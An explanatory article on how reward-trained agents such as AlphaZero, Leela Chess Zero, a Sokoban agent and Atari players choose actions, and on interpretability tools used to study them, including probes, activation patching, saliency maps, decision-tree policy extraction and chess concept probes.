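# How reward-trained agents choose their actions: interpretability of decision-making networks

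## How a reward-trained agent chooses an action, and what would explain the choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. In most current work the agent is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Such agents play chess and Go better than any human, solve box-pushing puzzles, mine for diamonds in the video game Minecraft and control robots. Developers write the scoring rule and the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but they do not specify how the trained network chooses a move from a chess position.

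Interpretability research tries to explain how a network arrives at its output. Much of it started with image recognition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of an image-recognition network detect edges, while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Since then, most of the work has been on language models, and much less on networks that choose actions. Yet these networks are better subjects in one respect, because a chess engine can check whether a move was good, and there is no comparable way to check most sentences.

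### Observation, action, return and value

At each step the agent receives an observation (such as a board, a camera image, or the angles of a robot's joints) and chooses an action. Its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the function that gives each available action $a$ a probability in situation $s$. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, a number that the designers assign to events. For example, Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of −0.01 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level.

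One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a situation, $V(s)$, is the expected return from that situation if the agent follows its policy. Most agents estimate this value.

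An agent starts on square B of a grid one square high and five squares wide, labelled A to E, and can step left or right. Picking up the coin on A gives a reward of 0.5, picking up the coin on E gives a reward of 1, and either ends the episode. Stepping left from B earns 0.5 immediately. Going right reaches E on the third step, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the agent's policy goes right from B with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and always continues right from C and D, the value of B under that policy is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.748. The best possible policy would get 0.81, so the agent's policy has a regret of 0.062. If $\gamma$ were 0.6, going right from B would return only 0.36, and stepping left would be the better choice.

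Working backwards gives the same numbers. D is worth 1, C is worth 0.9 × 1, and going right from B is worth 0.9 × 0.9. The value of a situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, a relation called the Bellman equation. For chess, *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) sets $\gamma$ to 1 and gives every position a reward of 0 until the end of the game, when the reward is +1, 0 or −1. The value of a chess position is then the expected result.

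In other cases, the discount affects what the agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent with $\gamma$ = 0.99 that earns a final reward of 1. The discounted reward is 0.86 if the agent finishes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it finishes after 17, and the agent learns to hurry because of that small difference. The Sokoban agent had $\gamma$ = 0.97, so the +10 for finishing a level is worth about 2.2 from fifty steps away.

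### Two ways to train a policy

Policy-gradient methods learn from reward directly. The agent acts, records the return $G$ that followed each action, and changes its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(G - V(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The bracket is the return minus the agent's estimate of it, and $\eta$ is a small step size. On the five-square grid, a trip to the right from B returns 0.81 against an estimate of 0.748, so the update makes going right a little more probable. A step to the left returns 0.5, which is 0.248 below the estimate, so the update makes going left less probable.

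Plaat explains that the more steps separate an action from its reward, the less reliably the reward measures how good that action was, and that averaging out this noise takes many samples. Actor-critic methods therefore train two outputs together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value and provides a less noisy signal. The Sokoban agent learned this way over 250 million steps of play on a set of 900,000 levels, and then solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. It is model-free, meaning it was not given a model of the game for simulating moves before making them.

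Chess engines of the AlphaZero type learn differently. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from a network with random parameters and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. The network takes in a board and produces two things: a probability for each move (the policy head) and an estimate of the game's result (the value head). Around it sits an ordinary program, a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves for both sides. At each position in the tree the search follows the move $a$ with the highest

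$$Q(a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far behind that move, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $n(a)$ counts the visits it has had, $N$ is the total number of visits and $c$ is a constant. Good moves, moves the network favours and neglected moves all get a turn. When the search stops, the program picks its move according to the visit counts, and the same procedure then moves for the opponent.

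After the game the parameters change so as to reduce the loss

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a)\log p(a) + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the value head's estimate, $z$ is the actual result, $p$ is the policy head's output, and $\hat\pi$ is the share of visits that each move received. The last term keeps the parameters small. Suppose that a search of 100 simulations visited three moves 70, 20 and 10 times, and that the network had assigned them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The middle term would be 1.14. Its minimum, 0.80, would require probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

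The result $z$ appears only in the first term. The policy term falls as the policy comes to resemble the search, regardless of who won the game, so this training does not maximise reward directly. Instead, results train the value head, the value head guides the search, and the search's visit counts train the policy. *Policy Gradient Algorithms with Monte Carlo Tree Learning for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that a policy gradient weights each experience by its return, whereas AlphaZero-style training applies no such weight and assumes that most of what the search produces is worth copying.

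Grill and colleagues (2020) proved in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that visit counts approximate the move distribution that maximizes expected $Q$ minus a penalty for departing from the network's existing policy. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. If the optimal distribution stays fixed during the search, the two distributions differ on any move by at most $(A-1)/(A+N)$, where $A$ is the number of available moves and $N$ is the number of simulations. For 30 moves and 800 simulations, this bound is 0.035. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) restates the result as a limit in which the two distributions coincide as the number of simulations goes to infinity. With few simulations, the existing policy still strongly influences its own training target. A high probability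 from a network trained on visit counts therefore means that a search would visit that move often. This is usually, but not always, the move that wins most often.

### The agents under study

Researchers have studied the internals of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, more often than those of any other chess network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined a version that learned by imitation, through supervised training on an earlier model's search output rather than its own. The Minecraft agent VPT learned from both imitation and reward. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that it trained first on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then on reward for more than 230,000 hours of game time.

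The table uses three architectural terms. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position on a board or image. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. A transformer, the architecture used in language models, moves information between positions through components called attention heads.

| Agent | Observation | Network | Training signal | Imitation |
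|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi or Go board | Convolutional, with policy and value heads | Visit counts of its own search; game results | Of its own search only |
| Leela Chess Zero (version studied by Jenner and colleagues) | Chess board, one position per square | Transformer, 15 layers, 109 million parameters | Search output from an earlier model | **Yes** |
| Sokoban recurrent agent | 8×8 grid with seven possible contents per square | Three convolutional recurrent layers, run three times per step | Reward | No |
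| Maze network | Image of a maze | Convolutional | Reward for reaching a piece of cheese | No |
| DreamerV3 | Images or lists of numbers | Recurrent world model with a separate actor and critic | Reward, with the actor learning on sequences that the world model generates | No |
| VPT | Minecraft screen images, the last 128 frames | Convolutional network and transformer, 250 million parameters | Human play, then reward | **Yes, at first** |
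| Robot policies | Camera images, joint readings, sometimes a written instruction | Varies | Human demonstrations, reward, or both | **Often** |

The last column matters for any claim about where a mechanism came from. If Leela's network contains something like look-ahead, the network learned it from a teacher that looked ahead, whereas the Sokoban agent had no such teacher.

### Tools for looking inside

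When a network processes an observation, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Almost every interpretability method either reads these numbers or changes them.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes the activations $g$ and computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each possible answer $k$. In the Sokoban agent, each square of the board has 32 activations per layer, so a probe that predicts the direction in which the agent will next step onto a square, with five possible answers, needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. A classifier that small has little capacity to compute the answer itself. Bush and colleagues checked this by training a second probe on the raw board, because only the difference in performance between the two probes is evidence about the network. Even a large difference shows only that the information is present in the activations, and a network may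 well compute information that it never uses.

To learn what the activations cause, one has to change them. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, say a chess position and the same position with one pawn removed, and copies the activations at one chosen place from the second run into the first. If the move probabilities change a lot, that place carried information that affected the choice of move. Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, $g' = g + w$, to change behaviour in a particular way. The direction can come from a probe, in which case the vector used to detect "the agent will step here from the left" is also used to insert that information.

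Researchers mostly measure the effects of these experiments in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because equal changes in raw probability can differ greatly in importance. A fall from 51% to 50% hardly matters, while a fall from 2% to 1% halves the move's chances, yet both are one percentage point. In log-odds, the first fall is 0.04 and the second is 0.70. One of the patching experiments by Jenner and colleagues lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A move that starts at 50% has log-odds of 0, so this drop takes it to −1.88, which is a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.88})$ ≈ 13%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to 58%.

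The logit lens shows what a network would output if it stopped at a middle layer. It sends that layer's activations through the output head, which normally receives only the last layer's. With a language model, the result is a guess at the next word. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the method to Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and obtained a full set of move probabilities after every layer. They first had to adapt it because Leela rescales its activations after each step in a way that most modern language models do not. Their version sets the contributions of all later layers to zero but keeps the rescaling.

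The sparse autoencoder does without a list of concepts to look for. A single activation often takes part in representing several unrelated things, so reading activations one by one explains little. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

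$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss $L$ penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. Each column of $W_d$ is then a direction in activation space, and the hope is that it stands for one recognisable thing, such as an undefended bishop. A person still has to look at the positions that activate a feature and decide whether it does. (A transcoder has the same form but reproduces a layer's output from its input.)

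### What differs from language models

Researchers developed most of these tools for networks that produce or classify text. A language model can write out steps on the way to an answer, and even when those steps are unreliable, they suggest what to look for. A chess network outputs only about thirty probabilities, and a Sokoban agent outputs five, so the researcher has to guess what reasoning, if any, lies behind them and then devise a test.

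The inputs are also harder to manipulate. Jucys and colleagues cite a study of how GPT-2 handles numerical order, for which the researchers only had to type the beginning of a sentence about a war that started in 1732. Studying a choice in Minecraft requires rebuilding the scene, and because the agent picks its actions at random from its probabilities, the same scene can lead to different behaviour each time. Jucys and colleagues once saw VPT pick up the logs it needed for a crafting table, drop them and go off to find more trees. Reproducing this took over 500 episodes. Chess positions are easier to edit, but Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, and altering a whole history believably is much harder than altering a single board. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to play from the current position alone before they patched anything.

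Games provide ground truth for checking what a probe finds. A strong engine can supply the best line of play from a position, called the principal variation, for comparison. In a deterministic game like Sokoban, researchers can also run the episode and see where the agent goes. They can then label a position with what the agent will do later, such as whether it will push a box left off a certain square. Studies of text rarely use labels of this kind. The labels depend on the agent as much as on the board, and Bush and colleagues argue that an agent that plans would naturally represent such facts.

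The agent's behaviour also produces its training data. In its first and longest stage of training, a language model trains on a fixed body of text that doesn't depend on its predictions. An agent that learns by playing encounters only the situations its own choices lead to, and these change as its policy improves. A chess network that has stopped giving away its queen will rarely encounter positions where it has done so. Its moves in such positions may follow from habits that training never corrected, which is one reason researchers put agents into positions and mazes they design themselves.

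### Stored heuristics or internal planning

A network can choose good moves in two ways. It may use many heuristics, rules that tie features of the present situation to actions. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network can recognise that pattern from its geometry without computing what could happen next. Or the network may compute what could happen next and choose accordingly. The complete AlphaZero system does the second, since its tree search is a planning program. Whether the network also looks ahead when the search is switched off is an open question, and it is worth asking because such networks play well without search. Jenner and colleagues report that a bot using only Leela's policy network, with one pass per move, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

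Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent plans. The type of Sokoban agent in the table solves more levels when the experimenters make it stand still for a few steps first. We would expect a planner to improve with this extra computation, but a sufficiently elaborate set of heuristics might improve too. Older definitions of planning are little help either, because in reinforcement learning the term usually means consulting an explicit model of the environment, which a model-free agent lacks by definition.

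Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the demand for an explicit model and set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what the agent does. These conditions don't specify how the network makes its predictions. They point out that this is close to usage in neuroscience, where Mattar and Lengyel define planning as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

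Some of these conditions are harder to test than others. A probe that can read an agent's next ten moves from its activations supports the first condition but does little to support the second, because an agent acting on habit also has predictable moves, and its network could encode them without weighing alternatives. Evidence of evaluation has to show something like a candidate route that appears in the activations and is then replaced by a better one, after the network could have detected the first route's flaw. Testing the third condition requires writing a different plan into the activations and checking whether the agent carries it out. Look-ahead, the use of information about later moves within one pass of the network, is a weaker property than planning in this sense, and a network could have it while meeting the second condition only partly or not at all.

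## Explanations from outside the network: saliency maps and readable copies of a policy

Some methods explain a game-playing network's choices without examining its internals. Researchers alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes, or they train a simpler program to choose the same actions and then study that program. Both methods require little more than the ability to run the agent, so they work with almost any architecture.

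### How a perturbation saliency map works

A saliency map is a heat map over the input that marks the regions the output depends on most. Some saliency maps use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found gradient maps hard to read and instead removed information one region at a time. Their agents were recurrent networks, each with an actor and a critic, that played Atari 2600 games.

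The procedure takes the current frame $I$ and a blurred copy of it, $A$, and mixes the two around a chosen pixel $(i,j)$:

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is largest at $(i,j)$ and falls towards 0 along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so $I'$ is the original frame with a soft smudge at that spot. If the ball in Pong is there, the smudge makes its exact position uncertain. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add its own edges and colour.

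The network then processes both frames. The saliency of the spot for the policy and for the value is

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u(I) - u(I')\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V(I) - V(I'))^2$$

where $u$ is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network's last step (softmax) turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues computed one score for every patch of 5 pixels. For a frame of 80 × 80 pixels, that means about 256 extra runs of the network. They enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the frame and coloured it blue for the actor and red for the critic.

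Suppose the logits for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0, and smudging the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The saliency of the ball is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If a smudge somewhere else raised all three logits by 3, the saliency there would be 13.5, but the action probabilities would not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A region can therefore be bright on the map without affecting the choice of action.

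### What researchers read off the maps

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, saliency was almost entirely on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But their procedure blurs only the current frame. The network's recurrent state could still have held the ball's position from earlier frames, so low saliency on the ball does not establish that the agent ignored it.

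In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around above the wall. The critic's saliency settled on one end of the wall and stayed there for 70 frames, which the researchers interpreted as a "tunneling mode". In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency of several weak agents followed the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, which they found included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

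They also ran one test in which they knew the right answer. They trained agents to predict an expert's moves and added a few pixels to each frame that revealed the expert's most probable move. Control agents received random pixels in the same place. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps were clearly different. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% judged the control agent's strategy more robust when they saw only the video, and 58.1% when they also saw the saliency maps. The method can evidently find a strong dependence on a known region. Claims about tunnelling or aiming go further, because they describe what the network does with the information.

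### Testing the claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of these three, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. Other claims were hard to test, such as the statement that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

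Smudging part of a frame changes the image without changing the game's internal state, and it produces frames that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues changed the internal state instead. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with an editable state, to move objects and have the game draw the new frames. They also stated each claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If such a claim is right, those objects should remain salient when the experimenter changes the scene in ways that preserve their meaning.

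They tested three such hypotheses on agents they had trained. For Breakout, they hypothesised that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims at it. They shifted the wall sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the wall did not restore the original pattern.

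The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a game in which the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between −0.10 and 0.29. The agent did depend on the score, as the maps suggested, but the maps did not show how.

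The last hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. In perturbation maps of ordinary play, closer enemies were modestly more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so distance did not cause the pattern seen in ordinary play.

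None of the three hypotheses passed its test. This does not refute the other claims individually, since Atrey and colleagues tested their own hypotheses on two games and used a different Breakout agent from the one Greydanus and colleagues had studied. An agent might also aim at tunnels only on the side of the wall where it usually digs them. The saliency would then depend on location, as it did in the test, and "the agent aims at tunnels" would still be too general a description.

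### Repairs since then

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, published a more selective map in the same month, so it was a parallel repair and not a reply. Their method, SARFA, explains one chosen action $\hat a$. It uses $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and compares $s$ with a situation $s'$ from which one feature is missing, such as a chess position without one of its pieces:

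$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the other moves change relative to one another. The score $S$ is high only if removing the piece hurts the chosen move in particular, without changing how the other moves compare.

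For example, an agent might have three moves with $Q$ values of 2, 1 and 1, and play the move worth 2. Removing a knight lowers that move's value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives $\Delta p$ = 0.42, $K$ = 1 and a saliency of 0.59. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 2. The chosen move loses as much value as it did without the knight, but its advantage over the others stays the same, so the queen's saliency is 0. Removing a pawn that had kept the second move's value low raises that value to 3. The pawn's saliency is 0.46, so the formula reduces the score of such a piece but doesn't bring it to 0.

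Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles. The players solved 56.7% without a map, 72.4% with a SARFA map, 40.8% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.6% with maps from an older method that uses only the drop in the chosen move's $Q$. Maps that highlight the wrong pieces therefore seem to be worse than no map. The paper's text calls the older method marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures.

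These results concern how useful the maps are to people. The moves came from Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches through sequences of moves, and a SARFA map does not reveal that search. The formula uses only $Q$ values, so a lookup table with the same values would produce the same map. All perturbation maps have this limit, because they measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and many different computations can have the same sensitivities.

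More recent work has tried to turn saliency into a measurement that experiments can check. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency that falls on each object, average it over a fixed set of inputs, and track the resulting profile throughout training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the profile must come from the network's parameters. They then compare agents that differ in one respect, such as the learning algorithm or the reward, and check the differences against behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. They report that different algorithms produce different profiles, which correspond to measurable differences in behaviour, and that some agents in a simulated body came to rely too heavily on redundant senses. They accept that a profile alone cannot show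 whether the policy uses a feature.

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained agent, so saliency maps cannot be checked against it. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) therefore built a test object whose workings are fully known, a software version of the Atari console. Its two implementations exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games and supply approximate gradients. A researcher can ask which byte of a game's program influences a given pixel, then check the answer against the console's design. The paper demonstrates this only on the path from joystick to screen. Such tests could reveal faulty explanation methods, but they do not explain how any agent chooses its actions.

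### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Policy extraction replaces the network with a policy that a person can read or a proof program can check, often a decision tree. Each internal node of the tree tests one feature against a threshold, such as whether a ball's speed exceeds 2. The results determine the path to a leaf, which specifies an action.

The obvious way to train the tree is to record the network's actions in the situations it encounters. But the tree will make mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by letting the copy play and asking the network what it would have done in each situation the copy reaches. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adds a weighting to this procedure:

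1. Let the network play in the first round and the latest tree in every later round, and record the situations.
2. Label each situation with the network's action and add it to all the earlier data.
3. Draw a training set from these data, choosing each situation with a probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Train a new tree on this set, and after the last round keep the tree that performs best.

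The weight in step 3 is the return lost by taking the worst available action instead of the best. On the five-square grid with a discount of 0.9, the best play from square B returns 0.81 and stepping left returns 0.5, so B has a weight of 0.31. A wrong step on C or D only delays the agent, and their weights are 0.17 and 0.19. The tree therefore trains most often on B, where a mistake loses the most return. If the network has a policy but no $Q$ values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead. The weight then reflects how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which is not necessarily the action that loses the most return.

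In Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. A tree with 127 nodes reached 20. The trees used a short list of numbers describing the ball and the paddle, while the network used the screen.

VIPER's main purpose was verification. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall in place of the opponent, and VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played it perfectly in trials. Because the tree and the game's physics both consist of linear pieces, "the ball always comes back up within 40 steps" can be written as a large formula of linear inequalities, and a solver can search for a starting position that violates it. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss. The researchers added one node to the tree, and the solver then proved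 that the revised tree never loses. Each check took under 5 seconds.

The copy is harder to read than to verify. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents, but large trees are a problem even with one. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to come close to the network's return on a simulated running robot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but no person could work through a deep tree to predict its choices. VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

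### Chess tactics and strategy programs

Logical rules can be much shorter than trees because they can use concepts from the game. One rule, for example, defines a fork as a move after which the moved piece attacks two squares that hold opposing pieces. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) tested seven such rules on 325,830 positions from online games, measuring how often each rule applied and how far its suggested moves fell short of an engine's best moves. Five of the seven rules did better than random moves when judged by Maia, an engine trained to play like a human beginner, but all seven did worse than random when judged by Stockfish. The rule for forks applied in 32% of positions. A rule for attacking a piece applied in 96%, which makes it too general to give much information about a position.

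Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, learned chess rules automatically from 1,297 moves by beginners. They also trained a transformer to write short programs that steer an agent around a grid. The programs matched or beat those of an earlier method on five of six tasks, and the search tried at most 63 programs per task, compared with hundreds or thousands for the earlier method. They left testing whether people understand the results to future work. The preprint discusses no work later than 2023, so the experiments may be several years old.

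The rules of Krishnan and Martens came from a system built in 1992, and the later ones came from human games and from reward, so neither project copied a neural network. The rules show what a readable strategy could look like and how much chess a readable rule leaves out. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, surveyed 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that explanation has been explored less than evaluation and move choice. They warn that a plausible explanation may be neither correct nor faithful to the process that selected the move.

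### Same actions, different mechanism

A copy can be called faithful if it chooses the same action as the network in nearly every situation, but researchers can measure this agreement only in the situations they try. In the simplified Pong game, the network and its tree both had perfect scores, yet Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not have the flaw that the solver found in the tree. They also say they had no way of knowing whether the network had other flaws. The proof covers only the repaired tree, so users have its guarantee only if they run that tree in place of the network.

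Even a copy that agreed with the network on every action might not show how the network chooses its actions. A decision tree compares current features with thresholds and doesn't work out what would happen after a move. If VIPER copied a network that chose its moves by planning, the tree could reproduce every move without planning, and reading it would give the wrong explanation of how the network decides.

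## Probing for the concepts an agent uses

A concept probe tests whether a network's activations encode concepts that people use, such as material, king safety and pins in chess. AlphaZero is a good subject because it learned without human examples, whereas an image classifier might encode human concepts simply because people chose its categories.

### Building a probe for chess

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as mobility, which compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move, take a range of values. A program computes these values, so nobody has to label positions by hand. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation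 function combines scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. The researchers wrote 116 more, for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

The procedure for one concept is as follows:

1. Draw positions from 100,000 recorded human games and remove duplicates. For graded concepts, use 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, make sure that half the positions contain the concept.
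2. Run the network on each position and record the activations $z$ after one of its 20 layers. Each layer has 256 activations per square, or 16,384 in total.
3. Find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the concept's value $c$ from the activations.
4. Score the predictions on the test positions.
5. Repeat for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different points in training.

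Step 3 minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (w\cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda\,(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|)$$

where $N$ is the number of training positions and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, $w\cdot z + b$ first passes through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1.

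The score for a graded concept is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Suppose that four positions have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5, compared with 5 for guessing the average, so $r^2$ is 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, which makes coin-flipping worth 0 and 90% accuracy worth 0.8.

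### Which concepts the network represents, and where

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a longer preprint of the same study, describe results for individual concepts in the trained network:

| Concept | How well the probe reads it | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score for the position | $r^2$ above 0.75 | Reaches this level after 10 layers |
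| Can the player capture the opponent's queen? | High accuracy | Rises over the early layers |
| Could the opponent give checkmate in one move? | High accuracy | Rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's score for threats | Fairly low | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Number of pieces one side has | Easily, even from the raw board | Flat |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low | Low even at its peak |

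For many concepts, the score rises over the first layers and levels off after about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that the later layers select a move or compute something they did not probe for. The rise is gradual partly because each convolutional filter covers only three squares by three, so information about a bishop at one end of a diagonal needs several layers to reach the other end. Early layers can only represent captures by nearby pieces.

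The score for threats may have fallen because the network uses the information in an early layer and then discards it, or because later layers encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In both cases, a researcher who probed only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network had never computed it.

Low scores are also ambiguous. Stockfish's score for threats reflects both whether threats exist and how serious Stockfish judges them to be, and the network may weigh them differently. The sparsity penalty can also lower scores. If the network marks a vulnerable queen by an activation on the queen's own square, a complete probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares, but the penalty discourages weights for squares where queens are rarely in danger. Pawn concepts scored badly more often than others, perhaps because there are more pawns than other pieces and the information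 is spread over more squares.

The probe's errors were also informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The researchers found this pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried.

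They also interpret the probe for checkmate as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. However, whether a player can mate in one is a fact about the present position, and the network could recognise many such mates by their pattern. Stronger evidence of look-ahead requires probes for the moves that will follow.

### Whose computation does a probe measure?

A position determines the value of every concept on the list, so here too the probe might compute a concept itself rather than read it from the network. The network cannot add information to its input, but it can make that information easier to use. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A linear probe therefore measures how well a simple linear function can recover a concept from the network's activations.

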